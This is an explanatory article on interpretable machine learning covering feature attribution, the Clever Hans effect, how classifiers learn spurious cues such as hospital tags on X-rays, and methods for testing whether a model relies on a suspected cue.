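# The questions interpretable machine learning asks: which cues a model uses and which inputs drive its predictions

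## The two questions and the terms they need

Interpretable machine learning is research on making trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a program that turns inputs into predictions using a rule learned from examples, and that rule is usually too large for anyone to read. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* adopts Tim Miller's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Two questions motivate much of the work. The first is whether a model relies on properties of the input that are relevant to its task or on accidental patterns in its training data. The second is which parts of a particular input produced a particular prediction.

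Suppose that a company trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats the sicker patients, and its technicians put a small tag with the hospital's name in the corner of every film. In the training data, then, a film with a tag shows pneumonia more often than a film without one. The classifier does well on further films from the same two hospitals. It may have learned to recognise the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves in a lung, or the tag, or some mixture, and the accuracy figure is compatible with all of these. Whether the classifier relies on the tag is a question about its behaviour in general. Which regions of one patient's film produced that patient's score is a question about a single case, and a doctor may ask it even of a classifier that works perfectly well. (The example is an invention, though medicine has real ones.)

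People ask these questions for different reasons. An engineer has to decide whether to release the classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, argue that the error rate on test data is not enough to decide this, because a model that depends on an accidental correlation will probably fail wherever the correlation is missing. A scientist may hope to learn about the disease itself from a model that predicts it well. Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that scientists in many fields have kept using linear models, whose coefficients they can interpret, even when other models are more accurate. Someone refused a loan on the basis of a bank's model cares about that one decision and wants to know which entries in the application counted against them.

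*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same distinction with a spam filter. A user can ask why the filter marked a particular message as spam, or how it tells spam from other mail. She can also ask what distinguishes spam from normal mail. That question is about the mail itself, and the filter may never have learned the answer. Users also ask, for example, why the model did not return a different outcome and what change to the input would have produced one.

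### Terms

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number, the output score f(x). A classifier with several classes returns one score per class. An explanation concerns one of these scores, usually the raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. An input part is a unit of the input that can receive its own score, such as a pixel, an image region, a column in a table, a word or a document. Most papers call this a "feature". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives pixels and tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as examples and allows for units specific to a field. The analyst picks the unit, and this choice affects the explanation. For example, the hospital tag can receive one score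 as a region, or its several hundred pixels can each receive a score, though no single pixel is a tag.

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, which is the correct answer attached to each training example. A cue may be in one part of the input, like the tag, or spread across all parts, like the overall brightness of a film. A model's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the cue and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

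A relevant cue is connected to the label by the task itself, so it stays predictive on data from other sources. For example, cloudy patches in the lung are relevant to pneumonia in any hospital. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task; "shortcut", "artifact" and "confounder" are common names for roughly the same thing. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) illustrate the distinction with a car classifier, where the body of the car is a robust cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one. They require a robust cue to cause the label, which is too narrow for the pneumonia example because the disease causes the patches.

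Inspecting the classifier can show that the tag changes the score, but not that the tag is spurious. The tag is spurious because of what people built the classifier to do. For a program that sorts the same films by hospital, the tag would be the relevant cue and the lungs would be a distraction. Mucsányi and colleagues make the general point that people define tasks, which are not inherent to the data. Training on films paired with diagnoses favours any property that correlates with the diagnosis, so someone has to supply the knowledge that pneumonia does not cause a hospital's name to appear on a film. Some cues are harder to judge. A bedside film suggests that the patient is too ill to stand, which is relevant to the patient's condition. Whether the classifier should use that cue depends on whether the hospital wants a reading of the lungs or a best guess from everything available.

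An attribution is a list of scores, one per input part, meant to say how much each part contributed to one prediction. Drawn over an image or a text it makes a heatmap. Most attributions compare the input with a baseline x′, a reference input (or set of inputs) that stands for the absence of the parts. Common choices include an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Many methods also aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline:

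φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φ_i is the score of part i and d is the number of parts. The score can depend heavily on the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes an input part that is very important across the dataset but scores close to zero on an input where it takes its mean value, because the method measures its effect against a baseline of zero.

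A local explanation explains one prediction, and a global explanation explains the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For a linear model the two are nearly the same, because each feature has the same weight for every input. In other models they can differ greatly. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that detects ships, where the wheelhouse is a good indicator in some photographs and the sails or the bow in others. Averaging the heatmaps over all ships highlights only the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put a ship.

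### Clever Hans

The standard name for a model that gets the right answers from a spurious cue is "Clever Hans", after a horse. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Berlin and believed he had taught the horse to read, spell and calculate. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no deliberate trickery, and strangers could get correct answers from Hans when von Osten was absent. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then investigated more closely from 13 October to 29 November, with his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst's book on the case was published in German in 1907 and in English in 1911.

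In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes tests in which an experimenter held up number cards, sometimes so that the questioner could see the number and sometimes so that nobody present could. The horse, Hans, tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so that only he could have known the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, and 29 out of 31 when they repeated the problems knowing the sums. Pfungst also used large blinders to test whether Hans needed to see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly did not.

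Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, the questioner bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and a circus manager on the commission had missed it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans would also start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

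Hans received bread or carrots for correct answers, and the questioner's movements ordinarily accompanied every correct answer, so he could earn the reward by either counting or watching. A classifier trained on tagged films is in the same position, because it can predict the label from the tag as readily as from the lung. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the term "Clever Hans" from animal psychology to machine learning, where it means relying on shortcuts in the training data instead of the relevant properties, and notes that authors seldom formalise it. The episode also changed laboratory practice in psychology. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions special apparatus that minimises contact between animal and experimenter.

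The machine-learning case that Lapuschkin and colleagues made well known also involves horses. In a public collection of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner, and nobody had noticed. An older type of image classifier had come to depend on the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Pfungst had likewise removed the cue and then supplied it where it did not belong.

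### Four meanings of "this part matters"

Saying that the corner of an X-ray matters to a prediction can mean at least four things. The output may be sensitive to the corner, so that a small change there changes the score. The corner may contribute relative to a baseline x′, accounting for a share of the difference f(x) − f(x′). Removing the corner and leaving the rest of the image unchanged may change the output. Or the corner may carry information about the true label, here whether the patient has pneumonia. The first three are facts about the model, given a baseline or a way of removing inputs, while the fourth is a fact about patients and films that doesn't depend on the model.

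Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate sensitivity from contribution with a small sum. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Somebody with a spare dollar should put it into the second, since the output is almost ten times as sensitive to it. But take a person who put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. Of the final $115,000, the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000, relative to a baseline of no investment. The ranking has flipped, and both rankings are correct. (Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities "local" and the contributions "global", which has nothing to do with local and global explanations in the sense above.)

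Sensitivity can also fall to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input grows, then stays flat. On the flat part, a small change in the input doesn't affect the output, so a method that scores inputs by slope gives this input a 0, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Classifiers can behave this way when they assign very high probability to an answer.

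In the investment model, a part's contribution equals the effect of removing it. The first investment contributes $105,000, and removing it lowers the total by the same amount. The two can differ when parts have overlapping effects. For example, an X-ray might show the hospital's name in two corners, and a classifier might return 1 if it finds at least one of these tags and 0 if it finds none. Removing either tag alone leaves the score at 1, so each has a removal effect of zero. But the score is 1 higher than it would be without any tags, so an attribution that satisfies completeness and treats identical parts alike must give each tag one half. An engineer who blanks out one region at a time would miss the score's dependence on the tags.

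Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a network that reads handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels in an image of a zero in two ways, by the effect of blanking each pixel alone and by its contribution relative to an all-zero image. They then blanked the pixels one after another in each order. The single-pixel ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the contribution ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that when many pixels do the same job, no single pixel stands out, but removing several together lowers the score.

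People most easily read a heatmap as showing which inputs carry information about the label, but an input can carry that information without being relevant in the other senses, and vice versa. The horse photographs illustrate the first case. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a deep neural network on that collection, where the source tag still predicted the label "horse" just as well. Cutting the tag out left the network's decision virtually unchanged, so the tag carried information that this model did not use.

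The opposite case involves a suppressor variable, which *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines as one that is independent of the label by itself but improves the prediction in combination with another variable. Suppose the brightness of a lung region depends on disease and on the exposure setting of the machine, while the brightness of an empty corner depends on the exposure alone. A good model subtracts the corner's brightness from the lung region's. If the region measures 7 and the corner 4, the score is 3, and the corner contributes −4 relative to a baseline of zero. Yet the corner alone does not predict the disease, even in the training data, so it is not a spurious cue, and the model is right to use it.

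A radiologist who saw that corner highlighted on a heatmap might well reject a sound classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that because various popular attribution methods give non-zero scores to suppressors, an expert cannot validate or fault a model simply by checking whether the highlighted parts relate to the disease. It is less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. The 2021 paper deliberately built them into synthetic data, and it notes that their effect in real applications is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

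Much of the dispute over attribution methods comes from treating these four meanings as one. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) attribute the number of competing methods to the lack of an agreed definition of "attribution". Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In their view, asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right for the choice between meanings, but a method can still be a poor measure of the meaning chosen. If an engineer chooses the effect of removal, for example, she can test a method by removing the part and observing the effect.

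The choice should depend on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of treating the inputs that an explanation leaves out, and finds that one works better for a credit-risk model and the other for a problem in biological discovery. The person refused a loan needs an explanation of the bank's model, because the refusal came from that model. An input the model ignores cannot explain the refusal, even if it predicts default well. The scientist wants to learn about the disease, so a large contribution from the empty corner of a film would mislead her. The engineer who is suspicious of the tag needs to know how the score changes across many films when the tag is removed.

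## How models come to rely on spurious cues

The engineer who suspects the hospital tag may first wonder why a classifier would use it at all, when the lungs are on the same film. The answer lies in how engineers train models. Nearly all classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation, in which a training program adjusts the model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. With n examples, the program minimises

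R(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ, the loss, measures how far the model's output for example x_i is from its label y_i. The formula contains no term for how the model arrives at its output, so any property that lowers the average loss will do.

### The arithmetic of a 95% cue

Suppose both hospitals now tag their films, and 500 of 1,000 training films show pneumonia. In 950 of the films, either one hospital's tag appears with pneumonia or the other's appears with healthy lungs. The remaining 50 films are the counter-evidence group, the examples in which a cue is present but points to the wrong label.

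The most common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693 on every film. A model that reads only the tag does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to whichever label usually goes with that tag. Its loss is 0.051 on the 950 ordinary films and 2.996 on the 50 exceptions, so the average is

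0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 0.20

The tag alone therefore removes about 70% of the loss, and three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions. To reduce it further, the model can learn to use the appearance of the lungs, or it can memorise the exceptions from details peculiar to each film. A large network can easily memorise 50 films, and doing so lowers the loss just as much as learning to read the lungs, but it doesn't help the model with new patients.

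Two models can be compared on new films. One uses only the tag, while the other uses only the lungs and is right in 95% of cases, whatever the tag.

| Test films | Tag only | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the training films | 95% | 95% |
| Tag unrelated to the diagnosis | 50% | 95% |
| Correlation reversed (tag agrees in 5% of cases) | 5% | 95% |
| Counter-evidence group alone | 0% | 95% |

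The first row is the usual test, in which engineers split a dataset at random into training and test parts. It cannot distinguish the two models, since even a model that is perfect on ordinary films and wrong on every exception loses only five percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the same problem affects validation data, which engineers use to choose between versions of a model. If those data share the spurious correlation, the engineer may well choose the version that exploits it best. Test accuracy therefore can't show whether a model relies on relevant cues. Checking that requires films that have the tag without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the tag.

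In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. At least three cues separated stars from moons in the training pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures identified shape as the intended cue.

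The problem also occurs with text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where models could often predict the right label from only one of the two sentences.

### Which cue a model learns

Most data contain several cues a model could use, and which ones it relies on depends largely on how predictive each cue is, how easily the model can extract it, and how rarely examples contradict it.

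A model can learn to rely on a spurious cue simply because that cue predicts the label better than the relevant one, even if the training procedure has no flaw. Suppose that the visible signs in the lungs give the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and the tag in 95%, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the tag is right about twice as often as the lungs, so the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on these data follows the tag. It then gets every film in the counter-evidence group wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to learn a spurious cue when the relevant one is noisier.

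A model can come to rely on a cue that is easy to extract even when another cue is more predictive. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Researchers long regarded it as a good thing, because it helps to explain why large networks don't just memorise everything. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a cue as simpler if fewer straight pieces were needed to form a boundary that separates the classes as well as that cue allows. A cue needs one piece if low values mean one class and high values the other, but six if the classes alternate in seven bands along the scale.

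In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The researchers then replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits destroyed the networks' performance, while replacing the photographs had no effect. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

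Another of their experiments resembles the arithmetic above. One simple cue predicted the label in 95% of cases, and many seven-band cues each predicted it perfectly. Six small networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, about 94 to 95% on new data, and 50% once the experimenters scrambled the simple cue. So the networks had relied on the simple cue and fitted most of its exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples. The same kinds of network reached 100% when the simple cue was missing, so they were able to learn the seven-band cues.

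These datasets are artificial, which raises the question of how far the result extends. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a "feature". They set out to establish the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature.

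In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a cue predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it, which they call "availability". Their data contained two hidden numbers, a core cue that gave the right label in 90% of cases and a shortcut cue that was never more accurate than that. They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, so that it varied over a wider range in the input. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could compute the best possible classifier. Even that classifier may put some weight on the shortcut when the cues are correlated, so they defined bias as the trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

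When two cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one, and when the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. This bias increased with the number of layers, and linear models showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of a wide two-layer network, in which the output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity (1.28 for a cue that is right in 90% of cases, 1.04 for 85%). The output is therefore more sensitive to the 85% cue once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, not its size.

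In images, larger cues can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a standard image network favoured the circle when it was four times as large, even though the square's colour was the more reliable predictor. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks depended on the background more than its predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. A hospital tag is small, but it looks nearly the same on every film, while pneumonia does not, and this consistency may well make the tag easy to extract.

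Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used the same pictures to measure the effect of rare exceptions. They kept the number of training images fixed and changed the percentage of each kind of bird shown on the wrong background. The network's accuracy on new pictures was as follows.

| Exceptions in training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
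|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Accuracy on ordinary waterbirds rises as accuracy on the exceptions falls sharply, so someone who tested the model only on ordinary pictures would conclude that the training data had improved. In the 5% condition, 240 of the 4,795 training images were exceptions. Le and colleagues report training accuracy close to 99%, so the network must have fitted most of those exceptions, but it still misclassified more than half of the new waterbirds on land.

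In the last row, the network scored 34% and 22% on the two groups of exceptions, even though it saw no exceptions in training. A network that used only the background would have scored 0% on both, so this one had also learned something about the birds. Some of that knowledge probably came from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On natural images, then, networks appear to rely on a spurious cue to varying degrees, and the complete reliance on one cue that Shah and colleagues found looks like an extreme case.

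More data does not necessarily help. Ten times as many films from the same two hospitals would contain ten times as many exceptions, which are harder to memorise, but the tag would still be right in 95% of cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that come from how people collected the data, like the tags, from those that exist in the world. Waterbirds do spend more time on water than other birds, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would contain that correlation.

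The design of the network and the details of training also affect which cues a model relies on. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used position as a shortcut in the stars-and-moons task. They also say that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

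### The dispute over texture

For several years the best-known example of a preferred cue was texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks mostly classified that image as an elephant, while people mostly saw a cat. Many later papers took this to mean that these networks have a built-in preference for texture.

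Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that the texture in these pictures carried colour and pieces of outline with it, and that covering the background as well as the object strengthened the texture's signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The criticism about the background fits the work on availability. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks classified increasingly by shape as the experimenters faded the texture out of the background.

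Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They blurred away fine texture, turned pictures grey, or cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling large tiles disrupts the overall shape, and shuffling smaller ones also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The numbers below are accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

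| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The older network relied most on local shape, and a better training recipe reduced that reliance without changing the basic architecture. In the same paper, networks for satellite images relied more on texture, and networks for medical images relied more on colour. These results are evidence against the idea that an architecture comes with a fixed preference for certain cues.

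The results from Burgert and colleagues don't refute the original observation that networks can rely more on texture when it conflicts with shape. A network can do this and still lose little accuracy when texture is suppressed, because it can use shape instead. The suppression is also imperfect, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Blurring leaves some texture behind, and shuffling tiles introduces artificial edges that may cause errors for reasons unrelated to shape. The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the 2019 title makes, which is that networks can weigh cues very differently from people, in ways that depend on the training procedure and the kind of image. Texture also isn't usually a spurious cue, since fur, for example, is part of what a cat looks like in any photograph.

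### Medical cases

The cases below report performance as AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a real counterpart to the pneumonia classifier with the hospital tags. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Networks could identify which of the two sources a film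 came from in more than 99.9% of cases. The source alone predicts pneumonia well, since ranking the films by it gives an AUC of 0.861. Geirhos and colleagues mention a metal token on the films as one of the signs that revealed the hospital.

A drop in performance at a new hospital could also have other causes, such as different equipment or different patients. To isolate the effect of pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues resampled the training X-rays so that only the difference in rates between the two sources changed. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on its internal test set. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on the internal test set but not on the Indiana X-rays. This is strong evidence that the correlation between hospital and disease caused the drop.

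Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who needed training data quickly often took positive chest X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any sign of the collection predicted the label with few or no exceptions. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same collections but below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. Heatmaps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, outside the lungs. Some of the drop in AUC may reflect real differences between patients, but the near-perfect score on the original collections was no evidence that the networks had learned to recognise the disease.

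In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in one hospital system. Their network predicted fractures from the image with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on other variables. Matching on personal characteristics such as age lowered the AUC to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the request, lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Scanner type can predict a fracture because a patient who arrives after a fall may go to a different machine from one who comes for a routine appointment. Age is harder to call a spurious cue, because it is a real risk factor for fractures.

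Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using images from ISIC, a public archive. Coloured calibration patches appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions in the training images and none of the malignant ones, so a patch always indicated a benign lesion. Because there were no malignant images with patches, Le and colleagues made some by inserting patches into malignant test images. One network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one, although its average accuracy over the whole test set was 84%. Across five networks, average accuracy was between 83% and 86%, while accuracy on the worst group was between 12% and 42%. Inserted patches may look slightly different from real ones, so these figures are not estimates of how often such a network would miss a cancer in a clinic. The network was also poor at recognising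 malignant lesions without a patch, probably in part because benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training.

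## Testing whether a model uses a suspected cue

An engineer who suspects that the classifier uses the hospital tag can add the tag to films that lack it, or remove it from films that carry it, and see whether the output changes. If she can't edit the films well, she can measure accuracy on the counter-evidence group, where the tag points to the wrong diagnosis. For models that take several sources of input, such as a question and an image, a blunter test is to withhold one source entirely and see how accurate the model remains. These tests require only the model's outputs, so she can run them on a model whose inner workings she can't inspect.

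### Adding the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for the effect of adding a cue. Let j be the class that the cue accompanies in the training data. The tester takes inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to class j, adds the cue to each, and counts the share that switch to j:

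spurious score = P( ŷ(x + cue) = j | ŷ(x) ≠ j )

Here ŷ(x) is the model's predicted class for input x. Suppose the tag is associated with pneumonia. The engineer pastes it onto 400 untagged films that the classifier classifies as healthy, and it then classifies 352 of them as pneumonia. The score is 352/400 = 0.88.

Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal cues that nobody has suspected, so they needed networks that were known to rely on a cue. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In a set of hand X-rays sorted by age, for example, they added the tag to the images of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

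These cut-offs clearly separate two groups of networks, but they would be a poor standard for deciding whether to release a classifier. With a score of 0.3, which falls between them, a pasted tag changes the diagnosis on nearly a third of the films the classifier had called healthy. A "normal" network has also passed tests for only three cues.

The score also does not reflect changes too small to alter the predicted class. If the tag raised the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 45% on every film, no diagnosis would change and the score would be zero. Recording the shift in probability as well would reveal such changes. A pasted tag also covers part of the film and adds sharp edges, either of which could affect the output. To check for this, the engineer can paste a blank rectangle of the same size in the same place. If the rectangle changes as many diagnoses as the tag does, the hospital's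 name is probably not causing the changes.

### Accuracy where the cue misleads

Researchers can use the counter-evidence group to test a model on real, unedited examples. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic online comments. They measured accuracy in 16 groups, one for each combination of label (toxic or not) and identity mentioned (Muslim, female and six others). BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% in its worst group.

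A gap like this suggests that the model relies on identity words, but the comments in the worst group may just be harder to judge. Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained BERT's final layer on data in which the suspected cues no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% while average accuracy fell slightly to 91.0%, so the difficulty of the comments can't explain the whole gap.

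A comparison group helps separate reliance on a cue from general difficulty. As a screening step, the automated procedure UNMASK compares how often the model predicts the cue's label in the counter-evidence group with how often it does so when the cue is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence is associated with the label "contradicts".

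Suppose that 200 pairs have a negation word but are not contradictions, and the classifier labels 60 of them as contradictions anyway. Among 1,000 pairs with no negation word that are not contradictions either, it makes the same mistake 100 times. The error rates are 30% and 10%. A two-proportion test asks how surprising that difference would be if the true rates were equal. It pools the two groups to get a common rate of 160/1,200, or 0.133, and divides the difference by its standard error:

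z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 7.6

The test is one-sided because only a higher rate in the counter-evidence group would suggest reliance on the cue. At the usual 5% level, z has to exceed about 1.64, so chance is a very poor explanation here. With enough examples, even rates of 11% and 10% would pass, so the size of z doesn't measure how much the model relies on the cue. The test also doesn't rule out other differences between the groups. Pairs with a negation word might also be longer or share fewer words, and the classifier might be responding to that.

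*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, which leaves the counter-evidence group empty. This happened with the coloured patches in the skin-lesion images.

### Removing the cue

To find out whether the cue itself makes the difference, UNMASK removes it and leaves the rest of the example as unchanged as possible. One language model rewrites the sentence pair so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning has survived. If the second model rejects an edit, the first tries again with the reasons for the rejection. UNMASK then computes the change in the probability of the cue's label:

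Δp = p(cue's label | edited pair) − p(cue's label | original pair)

A cue counts as verified if the average Δp is negative, large enough (the threshold was 3 percentage points) and statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues this way on three training runs of each model. The table gives five of the cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The changes in probability are apparently for BERT.

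| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
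| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

All ten cues passed the screening step on both models, but removal confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. For three of the four cues that failed on RoBERTa, the effect of removal was below the threshold and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something else must have raised the error rates in their counter-evidence groups, which is a good reason not to stop at the screening step.

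The cue in the last row has the strongest association with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue that correlates strongly with a label. They are right in general, but this cue is a doubtful example. Its average effect is about the same as that of negation words, and it appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

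Flawed edits also make the smaller effects harder to interpret. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six changed it, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to 6 points, because it would correctly change its answer on those six. Effects of 11 to 15 points are well above that, but a 7-point effect is too close to it to rule out label changes as the cause without a larger audit.

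Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, with words such as "stupid" and "excellent" as the candidate cues. Removal verified none of the 13 cues that were common enough to test in two datasets. The classifier may still use these words. An edit has to keep the review's sentiment, so it will probably replace one negative word with another, and a classifier that reads sentiment words well should give the same answer. This kind of removal tests whether a model depends on particular words beyond what they contribute to the meaning.

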